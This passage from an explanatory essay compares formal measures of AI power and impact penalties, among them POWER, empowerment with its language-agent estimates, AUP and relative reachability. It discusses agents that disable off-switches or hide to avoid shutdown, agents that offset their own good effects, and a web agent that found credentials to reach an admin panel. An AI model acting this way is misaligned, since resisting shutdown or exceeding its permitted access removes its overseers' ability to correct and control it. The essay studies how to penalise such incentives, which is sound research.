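Besbes and colleagues derive how fast the expected maximum grows in each case. For bounded rewards, it levels off as it approaches the highest possible reward. It grows in proportion to √(ln n) for normal rewards and to ln n for exponential ones. For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, it grows in proportion to n^(1/α), which is the cube root of n in the table, where α is 3. Increasing the number of outcomes from 100 to 1,000 therefore adds 0.03 to the expected maximum under the uniform distribution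 and 8.4 under the Pareto. Two people who agree on the average reward and its standard deviation could still disagree about whether the extra 900 outcomes matter if they assume different distributions.

Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, which guarantees that the average exists. Normal and exponential rewards would also give finite averages. But a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean, so even an agent with no choices would have infinite POWER, and POWER could not distinguish between states.

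### Uncertainty that an agent can respond to

So far, the spread has been across possible goals. An agent may also be uncertain about the world, but that uncertainty adds option value only if the agent can learn more about the world before it acts.

For example, suppose the robot is in the hall, and one of the two rooms beyond will pay a point per step while the other pays nothing. Each room is equally likely to be the one that pays. There are three possible reasons for the uncertainty:

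- **The goal varies.** Half of the possible goals reward the workshop and half reward the garage. The robot knows its own goal.
- **The world varies, and the robot can respond.** The robot's only goal is to work with a delivery of parts, which has gone to one of the rooms. A light in the hall shows which one.
- **The world varies, and the robot cannot respond.** The goal is the same, but the parts arrive only after the robot has locked itself into a room.

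| Source of the spread | POWER in the hall | Best fixed plan | Option premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deliveries, with a light | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliveries after the choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The light gives the robot a valuable option, but the premium does not include that option's value, because a fixed plan can still contain an instruction such as "follow the light". The premium measures only the gain from knowing the goal. The gain from responding to the world is already included in the value of the best fixed plan.

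If the good room were worth 10 points and the bad room −9, the average would still be 0.5. POWER would rise to 10 when the goal varies or when there is a light, but it would stay at 0.5 when the parts arrive too late for the robot to respond.

*Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) makes the same distinction for a mine with an unknown environmental cost. The work was prompted by the proposed Pebble mine in Alaska, near an important salmon fishery. In the model, the price of ore rises just fast enough that an owner with typical costs neither gains nor loses by leaving it in the ground. If an owner will learn the environmental cost only after mining, only its average matters, and she can mine at any time if her expected costs are typical. But if she will learn the cost by some later date even without mining, she should wait at least until then.

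Partial information gives part of the benefit. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, a shopper who sees each item's value with an error that varies as much as the value itself gets about 71 per cent of the gain from seeing it perfectly. A larger error increases the spread of the values she sees but reduces the value of her choice.

### Fixing the reward scale

The premium is proportional to w, so the strength of a power penalty has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. Suppose a robot can open a door that increases its number of outcomes from one to three, which raises its POWER by w/2 under the formula above. Opening the door also earns the robot an extra 0.4 points a step on its task, and its designer subtracts λ times any gain in POWER from its reward.

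With λ at 1, raising w from 0.5 to 5 raises the penalty from 0.25 to 2.5, so the robot leaves the door shut instead of opening it. The designer could undo this change by cutting λ to 0.1 or multiplying the task reward by ten. The strictness of the penalty depends on the size of λw relative to the task reward, so it can't be judged from λ alone. Pindyck's threshold avoids this problem because the project's value and cost are both in dollars, and converting them to another currency leaves their ratio unchanged.

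Goals can also differ in scale. If one goal in a hundred has rewards 1,000 times larger than the rest, it has about 91 per cent of the weight in the average. A designer might therefore want to put every reward function on a common scale before averaging.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) describes STARC, a method from Skalse and colleagues for comparing reward functions. STARC first *canonicalises* each function, replacing it with a standard version that leads to the same behaviour. It then divides the result by a norm, a measure of its size.

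Dividing by size alone would not be enough. With the workshop, garage and closet goals equally likely, the robot's average attainable value was 8.4 at the junction and 6 in the hall. Suppose that, under every goal, the robot now loses 4.5 points when it enters the hall and gains 5 when it leaves on the next step. With γ at 0.9, the later 5 points are worth 4.5 when it enters, so its choices at the junction do not change. But once the robot is in the hall, it has already lost the 4.5 points and has yet to gain the 5, so its average attainable value there is 11. Entering the hall used to reduce average attainable value by 2.4 and now increases it by 2.6. A penalty on increases in average attainable value would therefore discourage the move, even though the robot can do exactly what it could before. Canonicalising removes offsetting gains and losses of this kind.

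The designer still has to choose a norm to measure each goal's size. Suppose one goal gives a point only in the workshop, and another gives a point in either the workshop or the garage. If size is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, both goals have size 1. If it is the square root of the sum of squared rewards, the second goal has size 1.41, and dividing by that would reduce each of its points to 0.71. Watching the agents would not show which norm is right, just as it would not show the right exchange rate between goals.

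## Other ways to measure the same power

POWER requires a probability for every goal and a common scale for rewards, neither of which the agent's environment provides. Other measures of power don't require one or both of these. They give different results from POWER, and from one another, mainly when options are nearly identical or work only some of the time.

### Counting options

The simplest alternative is to count the rooms the robot can end up in, which is three from the junction, two from the hall and one from the closet. This doesn't require assigning a value to any room.

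Economists who study freedom of choice have worked out what a person must believe to rank situations this way. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three axioms about sets of options from which a person picks one.

- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
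- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Anyone who accepts all three axioms must rank sets by the number of options they contain. For example, {*a*, *b*} must offer as much freedom as {*c*, *d*}. On their own, *a* and *c* offer equal freedom, and adding *b* to each keeps them equal, so {*a*, *b*} matches {*b*, *c*}. Likewise, *b* and *d* are equal on their own, and adding *c* to each shows that {*b*, *c*} matches {*c*, *d*}. The two original pairs therefore match each other. The same steps work for larger sets of equal size, and by the second axiom, larger sets rank above smaller ones.

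The third axiom causes trouble when options are nearly alike. A traveller who can only take the train has as much freedom as one who can only take a blue car. If both are then offered a red car as well, the axiom implies that they are still equally free, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other can only choose a car's colour. According to van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Pattanaik and Xu gave this example themselves and suggested dropping the axiom. In 2000 they proposed ranking sets of options by the smallest number of groups of similar options needed to cover each set. Somebody still has to decide which options are similar. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, shows that their ranking is the only one that satisfies three axioms, two of which refer to similarity.

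POWER can deal with the cars through correlated rewards. Suppose each vehicle's reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the two cars' rewards have a correlation of 0.95, and the train's reward is independent of both.

| Options | Number of options | Groups of similar options | Average reward of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, red car | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Blue car, red car | 2 | 1 | 0.13 |
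| Train, blue car, red car | 3 | 2 | 0.63 |

Adding the blue car to the train and the red car raises the average by 0.06, since some travellers care about colour. Adding the train to the two cars raises it by 0.50. This finer-grained answer requires someone to supply the correlation.

Counting needs only a list of options and a rule for telling them apart, and it can rank any two finite sets. It also fits the idea in the first axiom that a person with one option has no freedom, however good that option is. When the closet had an 80 per cent probability of being the robot's goal, it had four times the POWER of the hall, whereas counting puts the hall ahead by two to one. But a count doesn't reflect how reliably each option works, and if the agent can also choose at random between its options, having just two options gives it infinitely many lotteries.

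Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, in a comment on the economist Clemens Puppe, observe that for many economists in this field, including Pattanaik and Xu, the main reason to value freedom is that people, like Kreps's diner, do not know which preferences they will have when they choose. Average attainable value starts from the same uncertainty but gives each possible preference a weight. Without weights, if every preference ordering is possible, one set of options is at least as good as another under all of them only if it contains the other.

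### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney applies the same test to the sets of lotteries an agent could bring about, and asks which of two positions an agent with a random utility function would choose. He makes three assumptions about the distribution of utility functions instead of committing to a specific one. Reshuffling a function's utilities among the outcomes doesn't change its probability, every range of utility functions has a positive probability, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

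On these assumptions, a ranking of positions is a *weakly* convergent instrumental goal if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney examines four ways one position could give more power than another and proves a proposition about each.

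| Relation | What the more powerful position's set of lotteries contains | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The whole of the other set, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The whole of the other set, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other set, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other set, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

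The result for inclusion follows from geometry. If a lottery belongs to the larger set but not the smaller, it has a higher value than everything in the smaller set under some utility function, and under all utility functions close enough to that one. A random agent therefore has some chance of strictly preferring the larger set and no chance of strictly preferring the smaller. It picks at random when indifferent, so it chooses the larger set more than half the time.

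If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent strictly prefers the larger set. It can improve on its favourite lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and the new lottery still lies inside the larger set.

Relabelling makes many more positions comparable, but it weakens the conclusion. Suppose one path leads to a fixed lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another path offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the same outcomes, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If A and B swap labels, the fixed lottery becomes the first of the two on offer, so the path with a choice gives more power under permuted inclusion. But compared with the fixed lottery, both of its lotteries only shift probability from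 A to B. An agent that prefers A to B therefore takes the fixed lottery, an agent that prefers B to A takes the other path, and the two preferences are equally likely.

Permuted interiority rules out such cases, because the extra room breaks the tie for some agents. It still doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose the position with the larger set of lotteries. For example, one position might let an agent bring about any lottery that gives A at least a 70 per cent chance, while another offers only a fixed lottery that gives C an 80 per cent chance and A and B 10 per cent each. Once A and C swap labels, the fixed lottery lies strictly inside the larger set. But an agent that wants only C, and doesn't care about A or B, will choose the fixed lottery.

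If the final rooms are the outcomes in the robot's building, the hall ranks above the closet by permuted inclusion. The proposition then implies only that a random agent is at least as likely to enter the hall as the closet. When there are no ties, the actual chance of entering the hall is two in three, so the relations can understate how strongly agents converge.

Tarsney's approach requires a list of outcomes and the lotteries available from each position, but no reward scale or particular goal distribution. However, it leaves many pairs of positions unranked, and he proves that no complete ranking could be a convergent instrumental goal on such weak assumptions. It captures better than an average does the idea that some positions are more powerful than others on any reasonable weighting of goals. A ranking by POWER, by contrast, can reverse when the spread of possible rewards changes.

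None of the four relations implies power over other people. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has *absolute power* over the pizza, meaning that she could bring about any outcome with certainty.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a measure that would apply to any creature or machine that can sense and act. One of their models was the board game Othello, where players do better on average when they have more moves available. Counting moves doesn't work in general, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. So they turned to information theory and treated the world as a noisy telephone line between what an agent does now and what it senses later.

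*Mutual information* measures how much a person could learn about the message sent from the message received, in bits. It depends on how often the sender uses each message. The *capacity* of the line is the most mutual information that any pattern of use could achieve. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the line from its next n actions to its sensor reading n steps from now:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

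where A is the sequence of actions, S is the later reading, I is mutual information, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions for A. Actions with the same effect on the sensor count as one.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent could bring about. A robot that can sense which room it is in has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits at the junction for any n above 1, 1 bit in the hall and 0 bits in the closet. Noise reduces empowerment. If the robot chooses between two rooms but ends up in the wrong one a tenth of the time, it has 0.53 bits. If it ends up in the wrong one half the time, it has 0 bits because its choice makes no difference.

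*Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. The agent itself must perceive the effect. Klyubin and colleagues point out that if you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the effect, that control adds nothing to your empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might notice it. Conversely, an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash it sees has more empowerment than one that can't, even if the flash is of no use.

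Calculating empowerment requires the probabilities that link actions to sensor readings, and a value for n, but no goals, rewards or discount rate. Once n is fixed, empowerment ranks every pair of situations. It also measures only the difference that the agent's choices make. With independent uniform rewards, a robot whose controls do nothing still has a POWER of 1/2, but its empowerment is zero. Its option premium would also be zero, though calculating that requires a goal distribution.

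Empowerment can depend heavily on the choice of n. Turner and colleagues give a case where it depends on whether n is odd or even. The same thing happens if a robot in a lobby can enter any of three rooms but has to return to the lobby on the next step. After an odd number of steps, the robot could be in any of the three rooms, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number, it must be in the lobby, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment keeps alternating between these two values however large n gets. With uniform rewards, by contrast, the lobby's POWER approaches 0.625 as γ approaches 1, because the robot spends half its time in the lobby, where the reward averages 1/2, and half in the best of the three rooms, where it averages 3/4.

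Their other objection is that empowerment can miss whether an agent controls its position at different times independently. Imagine two buildings where a robot passes through one of two front rooms and then settles in one of two back rooms. In the first building, each front room leads only to the back room behind it. In the second, either front room leads to either back room. The robot has two possible locations at each step in both buildings, so its empowerment is 1 bit whether measured at the front rooms or the back. But if the rewards are in the left front room and the right back room, only a robot in the second building can collect both. With uniform rewards and γ at 0.5, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

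Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for one repair, replacing the single later reading with the whole sequence of readings. The first building then gives 1 bit and the second gives 2. In the lobby, however, each new visit to a room adds another 1.58 bits, so the total grows without limit as n increases. Turner and colleagues suggest considering only the sequences of states that fixed policies produce. A fixed policy picks the same room each time, which leaves three possible sequences and 1.58 bits at any horizon. They still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it is built from optimal value.

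### Goals a person can reliably attain

Empowerment gives no credit for reaching something worth having. The measure of people's power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* puts goals back in but keeps the logarithm. In its general form it is

Power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

where the sum runs over possible goals g. C(g, s) is the probability that the person would attain g from situation s if g were her goal, and ζ is a number greater than 1.

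The 2025 version chose the logarithm partly for convenience. Its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the whole formula from axioms and discounts C when a goal takes longer to reach. It assumes that power depends only on how attainable the goals are, that power rises as any goal becomes more attainable, and that goals which are equally attainable in two situations, or out of reach, don't affect the comparison. Power must then depend on the sum of some function of C over the goals. If making an already likely goal likelier is worth making an unlikely one less likely by the same amount, the function must curve upwards. If delaying every goal equally leaves the ranking unchanged, the function must raise C to a fixed exponent. And if a person's power in two unconnected situations is the sum of her power in each, power must be a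 logarithm of the sum over goals.

The upward curve makes the measure differ from an average. Heitzig and Potham hold that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes is more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses with four different possible results. With ζ at 2, the certain outcomes give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, and the coin tosses give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. The table compares these results with those of the other measures, using independent uniform rewards for POWER and treating each outcome as a goal in the last column.

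| Situation | Options | POWER | Empowerment | Goal attainment, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two outcomes, but the choice misfires 10% of the time | 2 | 0.63 | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Two coin tosses over four outcomes | 2 | 0.62 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One certain outcome | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One coin toss, no choice | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits | −1 bit |

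Empowerment is the same for two coin tosses as for two certain outcomes because the result reveals exactly which option the agent chose. POWER is lower for the coin tosses, but only because uniform rewards make most outcomes worth something, and a coin toss between two of them pulls the expected reward towards the middle. If each possible goal rewards just one of the four outcomes, POWER is 0.5 in both situations. A person with two certain outcomes can then fully achieve half of her possible goals, while a person with two coin tosses has a 50% chance of achieving any given goal. Average attainable value treats these as equally good. Anyone who thinks power includes being able to count on an outcome will want ζ above 1. None of Tarsney's relations ranks the two situations.

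It is less clear how far above 1 the exponent should be. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and they think a person who gets one of the k at random, with no influence over which, should have −log₂ k. This symmetry sets the scale, but it isn't evidence of how much people value reliability.

The other difference from an average of *optimal* values is that C allows for mistakes. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k options, and picks the one she wants with probability

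e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. A longer menu gives her more goals to attain but makes each harder to hit. Heitzig and Potham show that her power peaks when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

When β and ζ are both 2, the best menu has six options and gives her 1.09 bits. Two options give 0.63 bits and twenty give 0.65. A hundred give −1.05, so by this measure she would be better off with no choice. Empowerment keeps rising as the menu gets longer, because it assumes that the agent can use any pattern of actions without slips.

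This result depends on ζ as well as on the person's fallibility. If ζ were 1, a longer menu would always be better, though the gain would shrink towards zero. With the best menu, which has six options, the person gets what she wants only 60 per cent of the time. For a more accurate chooser, the best menu is longer, which brings the success rate close to one half. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the best menu from six options to three and raises the success rate from 60 to 79 per cent. A designer using the formula to decide how many choices to offer people would therefore want to choose ζ carefully.

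This measure needs more inputs than the others here: a model of the environment, a list of possible goals, a model of how the person and those around her behave, a discount rate and ζ. With these, it ranks every pair of situations and reflects both reliability and human error. It avoids the question of reward scale because every goal is either attained or not, so C always lies between 0 and 1. But it has its own version of the problem with the red and blue cars. Heitzig and Potham warn that the measure is distorted if the list divides some goals into many more variants than others. They consider making every state of the model a goal, but then the goals depend on how someone chooses to divide the world into states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland.

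### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

Most of these measures have been used only in toy worlds, since few real environments come with a list of states. Empowerment is an exception. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate it for agents that read and write text, such as a language model that browses the web. They hope to gauge an agent's general ability without writing a test for every task.

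*Effective empowerment* differs from the original measure in two ways. It measures the information in the actions an agent actually takes, not in the best possible pattern of actions, so an agent gets no credit for options it never tries. It also picks the later moment at random instead of looking a fixed n steps ahead, with nearer moments more likely at a rate set by γ. This removes the arbitrary horizon but requires a discount rate.

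An agent's power is hard to estimate from text because many sentences can describe the same state. The EELMA algorithm uses a pretrained language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that paraphrases get similar lists. It then learns to tell the observation that actually came later apart from a batch of observations taken from other runs. It does this once using only the current observation, and once using the agent's action as well. It estimates the agent's power from how much the action helps.

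Song and colleagues first tried this where they could calculate the right answer, in a small grid with boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. With paraphrased descriptions of the grid, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that counts each distinct sentence as a new state. An agent walled into two squares had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. Empowerment also depended on the agent's competence. Without instructions to reason before acting, it fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

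They then compared four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, on WebArena, a set of mock websites for testing agents. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, empowerment and reward were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. The correlation pooled over all the sites was only 0.39, but the best rival measure, which was based on how varied an agent's behaviour was, reached only 0.16.

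Some high scores did not reflect useful ability. In the Reddit tasks, Qwen went to the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its empowerment but not its success. In a customer-service test with three sizes of Qwen model, empowerment rose with size on airline tasks, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93 per cent of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented tool calls and received many different error messages, so their actions influenced what they saw next. Song and colleagues also note that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones, which a measure of reachable states cannot capture.

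Goals also affect these numbers more than the definition suggests, even though EELMA doesn't use the agent's task or reward. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would have an effective empowerment of zero, because its actions would carry no information. The estimates are above zero partly because the experimenters gave the agents many different tasks. A different mix would produce different actions and could change the score, so choosing the tasks in effect means choosing a goal distribution.

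The experiment most relevant to worries about power-seeking involved a login page. Song and colleagues changed one of the WebArena sites so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could reach the administration panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (Mutual information cannot be negative; the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The gap was clearest for passwords and was not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a correct username gives no access without the password. The benchmark gives no reward for logging in, so a score based on task success would not have singled out the moment the agent gained access to the panel.

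## Penalties on changes in attainable value

A designer who wants to subtract a power penalty from an agent's reward must choose four things. She needs a set of *auxiliary goals*, which are goals other than the agent's task, and a *baseline* to compare the agent's situation with, often what would happen if the agent did nothing. She also needs a rule for measuring how far the situation is from the baseline, and a number that sets the strength of the penalty.

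### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a penalty called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), "attainable utility" being their term for attainable value. It replaces the task reward R with

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal perfectly. Both sums run over the auxiliary goals.

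Suppose the delivery robot is at the junction and can now also wait there. The auxiliary goals are the workshop, the garage and the closet, and γ is 0.9. Each entry below is 0.9 times the attainable value of the room the robot would be in next.

| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Enter the hall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 7.29 | 8.10 | +0.81 |
| Garage | 7.29 | 8.10 | +0.81 |
| Closet | 8.10 | 0 | −8.10 |

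The absolute changes add up to 9.72 and the values of waiting add up to 22.68, so the penalty for entering the hall is λ times 9.72/22.68, or 0.43λ. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the penalty is 0.29 points. Ignoring later penalties, the robot should enter the hall only if doing so is worth at least 0.29 points to its task.

AUP adds up the sizes of the changes, whereas a penalty on changes in average attainable value would let the two gains offset part of the loss. Under AUP, an action that closed off the workshop and opened an equally good room would still incur a large penalty.

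The division only partly removes the penalty's dependence on reward scale. Doubling every auxiliary reward leaves the penalty the same, but adding one point to every state under every goal, which would not change any agent's behaviour, adds 10 to the value of waiting under each goal and cuts the penalty from 0.43λ to 0.18λ. Turner and colleagues also offer a version that divides by the penalty for some mild action, and neither change affects it.

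The penalty covers gains in attainable value as well as losses, although nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the right goal. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of the method, distinguishes actions that restrict what an agent can attain from actions that enlarge it, and counts both as commitments. The main argument for counting gains is that, when the designers are about to switch an agent off, hiding from them raises its attainable value for nearly every goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not deter the agent from hiding, which could prevent the designers from giving it the right goal even if it remained able to pursue that goal.

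### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured lost access to states instead. They define the reachability of state y from state x as γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route, averaged over chance. If there is no route, reachability is zero. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state s′:

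d(s, s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

where n is the number of states and y runs over all of them.

If the robot enters the hall instead of waiting at the junction, it loses all access to the junction (from 1 to 0) and to the closet (from 0.9 to 0). It gets closer to the other three rooms, but gains don't count, so the penalty is 1.9/5, or 0.38. The penalty for entering the closet is 0.70, because four rooms become unreachable.

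Earlier work on safe exploration tested only whether the agent could return to where it started. The hall and the closet get the same result on that test, as the table shows.

| Measure | Enter the hall | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot get back? (1 = no) | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| AUP, gains and losses | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| AUP, losses only | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent under the first measure would receive the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Once a task requires any irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the agent has no further reason to be careful.

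Relative reachability and AUP do not use empowerment as their measure because it can miss the loss of particular options. If an agent destroyed a vase but made some other object available, it could reach as many states as before, so its empowerment might not change. Relative reachability registers the loss because it compares access state by state, and AUP does so because it compares access goal by goal.

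Relative reachability is close to a version of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state. Either penalty can count only losses or both losses and gains. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting both can discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

### What to compare with

Like Traeger's option values, these penalties depend on the baseline they compare against as well as on what they measure. Each of the three common baselines can give an agent a reason to do something its designer doesn't want.

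| Baseline | The comparison | Possible bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things stood when the agent began | To stop changes that would happen anyway |
| Inaction | How things would be if the agent had never acted | To undo its own useful effects |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped its latest action | To leave delayed harm alone |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a conveyor-belt restaurant. A dish of sushi moves along the belt towards a customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. It would have no such reason if it compared the present with inaction, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

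The second problem arises when the task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. Under the inaction baseline, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose the penalty is 2 points a step and 15 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase safe loses 30 points, so once it has collected its reward, it does better to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gives the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

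AUP avoids this by using the stepwise baseline. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase. After that, the vase stays safe by default, so putting it back would be a new change with its own penalty.

However, comparing an action with a single step of inaction can miss slow effects. If an off-switch will stop the agent in two steps, an agent that waits for one step could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to change almost nothing. Turner and colleagues therefore use *rollouts*, which compare acting and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. At the end, an agent that disabled the switch is still running, while one that did nothing is off. With γ at 0.9, a goal that gives one point per step of running is worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

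Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to prevent delayed harm that it has set in motion, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to open a door to leave the house for the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back. Turner added on AXRP that AUP would penalize the agent again for closing the door, because saving the vase also changes its attainable values.

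Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the very beginning, where the door stays shut and the vase survives. But that baseline can lead an agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because it gives the agent a reason to undo its effects whether they are good or bad. Filan mentioned two possible ways to separate the two kinds of effect. One is to treat the wind differently from people's reactions to what the agent has done. The other is to let the agent offset the side effects of intermediate steps, such as opening a door, but not the results of the task itself. Turner expected both to become messy and exploitable in edge cases.

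"Doing nothing" is also hard to define in some settings. In a car on a winding road, it means a crash within seconds, so an agent whose actions are compared with inaction receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. In other environments, every available action closes off some options. Turner tentatively thought that a good default keeps the agent able to pursue whatever goal its designers later choose. He suggested that in a small gridworld, though not in the real world, the default could even be to maximise power. He agreed that this default would fail in the restaurant example, where the agent would grab the sushi.

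### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with one side effect the agent should avoid. The agent could push a crate into a corner permanently (Options), bump into a person (Damage), disable its off-switch (Correction), rescue a vase and then put it back on a belt (Offset), or block a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). It earned one point for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted two points if it caused the side effect.

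Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals, each with a random reward between 0 and 1 in every state, much like the uniform goal distribution in the main POWER example. The experiments compared full AUP, which used a perfect model of the grid to plan nine steps ahead, with versions that each changed one part of it.

| Method | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | None |
| AUP learned without a model, so without rollouts | Correction |
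| AUP, losses only | Correction |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Offset |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

Each failure matches a design fault. For example, the version that counted only losses disabled its off-switch because staying on is not a loss. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains, so the table is better evidence about design choices than about whether attainable value is a better measure than reachability.

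The strength parameter, λ, had a narrow useful range. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and incurred a penalty of λ. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished. In the Options grid, side effects returned when λ was small. The researchers suggested starting with a strict penalty and lowering λ until the agent becomes useful. They also found that five random auxiliary goals were enough in that grid, which suggests that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

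A later version of the relative reachability paper compared the measures under all three baselines, with 20 runs for each combination. Scores ranged from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and AUP both scored 0 with a starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with either inaction baseline. The simple test of whether the agent could return to the baseline state scored 0 on a box-pushing task under every baseline. With stepwise inaction, relative reachability and AUP did well on all the main tasks. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these faults "a bare minimum" and do not claim to have solved the problem of side effects.

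Their 2020 paper replaced the penalty with a reward. The agent expects an unknown second task to start where its current one ends, and it earns a bonus proportional to its average attainable value over possible second tasks. This is close to rewarding it for POWER, so the agent has a reason to block irreversible changes that it didn't cause, as when it takes the sushi in the restaurant example. If the world would otherwise move permanently from one state to another, an agent with γ = 0.9 has a reason to prevent the change unless the later state is at least ten times as likely as the earlier one to be the next goal.

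The remedy is to count a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have done it after following the baseline. In a deterministic environment, each task contributes the smaller of the values attainable from the agent's position and from the baseline's. The agent gets no credit for exceeding the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to interfere. In their tests, an exact version of the method caused no side effects or interference, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent without the future-task bonus.

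### SafeLife

The exact methods needed worlds with few states, but SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who built the benchmark, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that penalties such as AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

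*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests a penalty of this kind. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and its reward did not depend on the green cells. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

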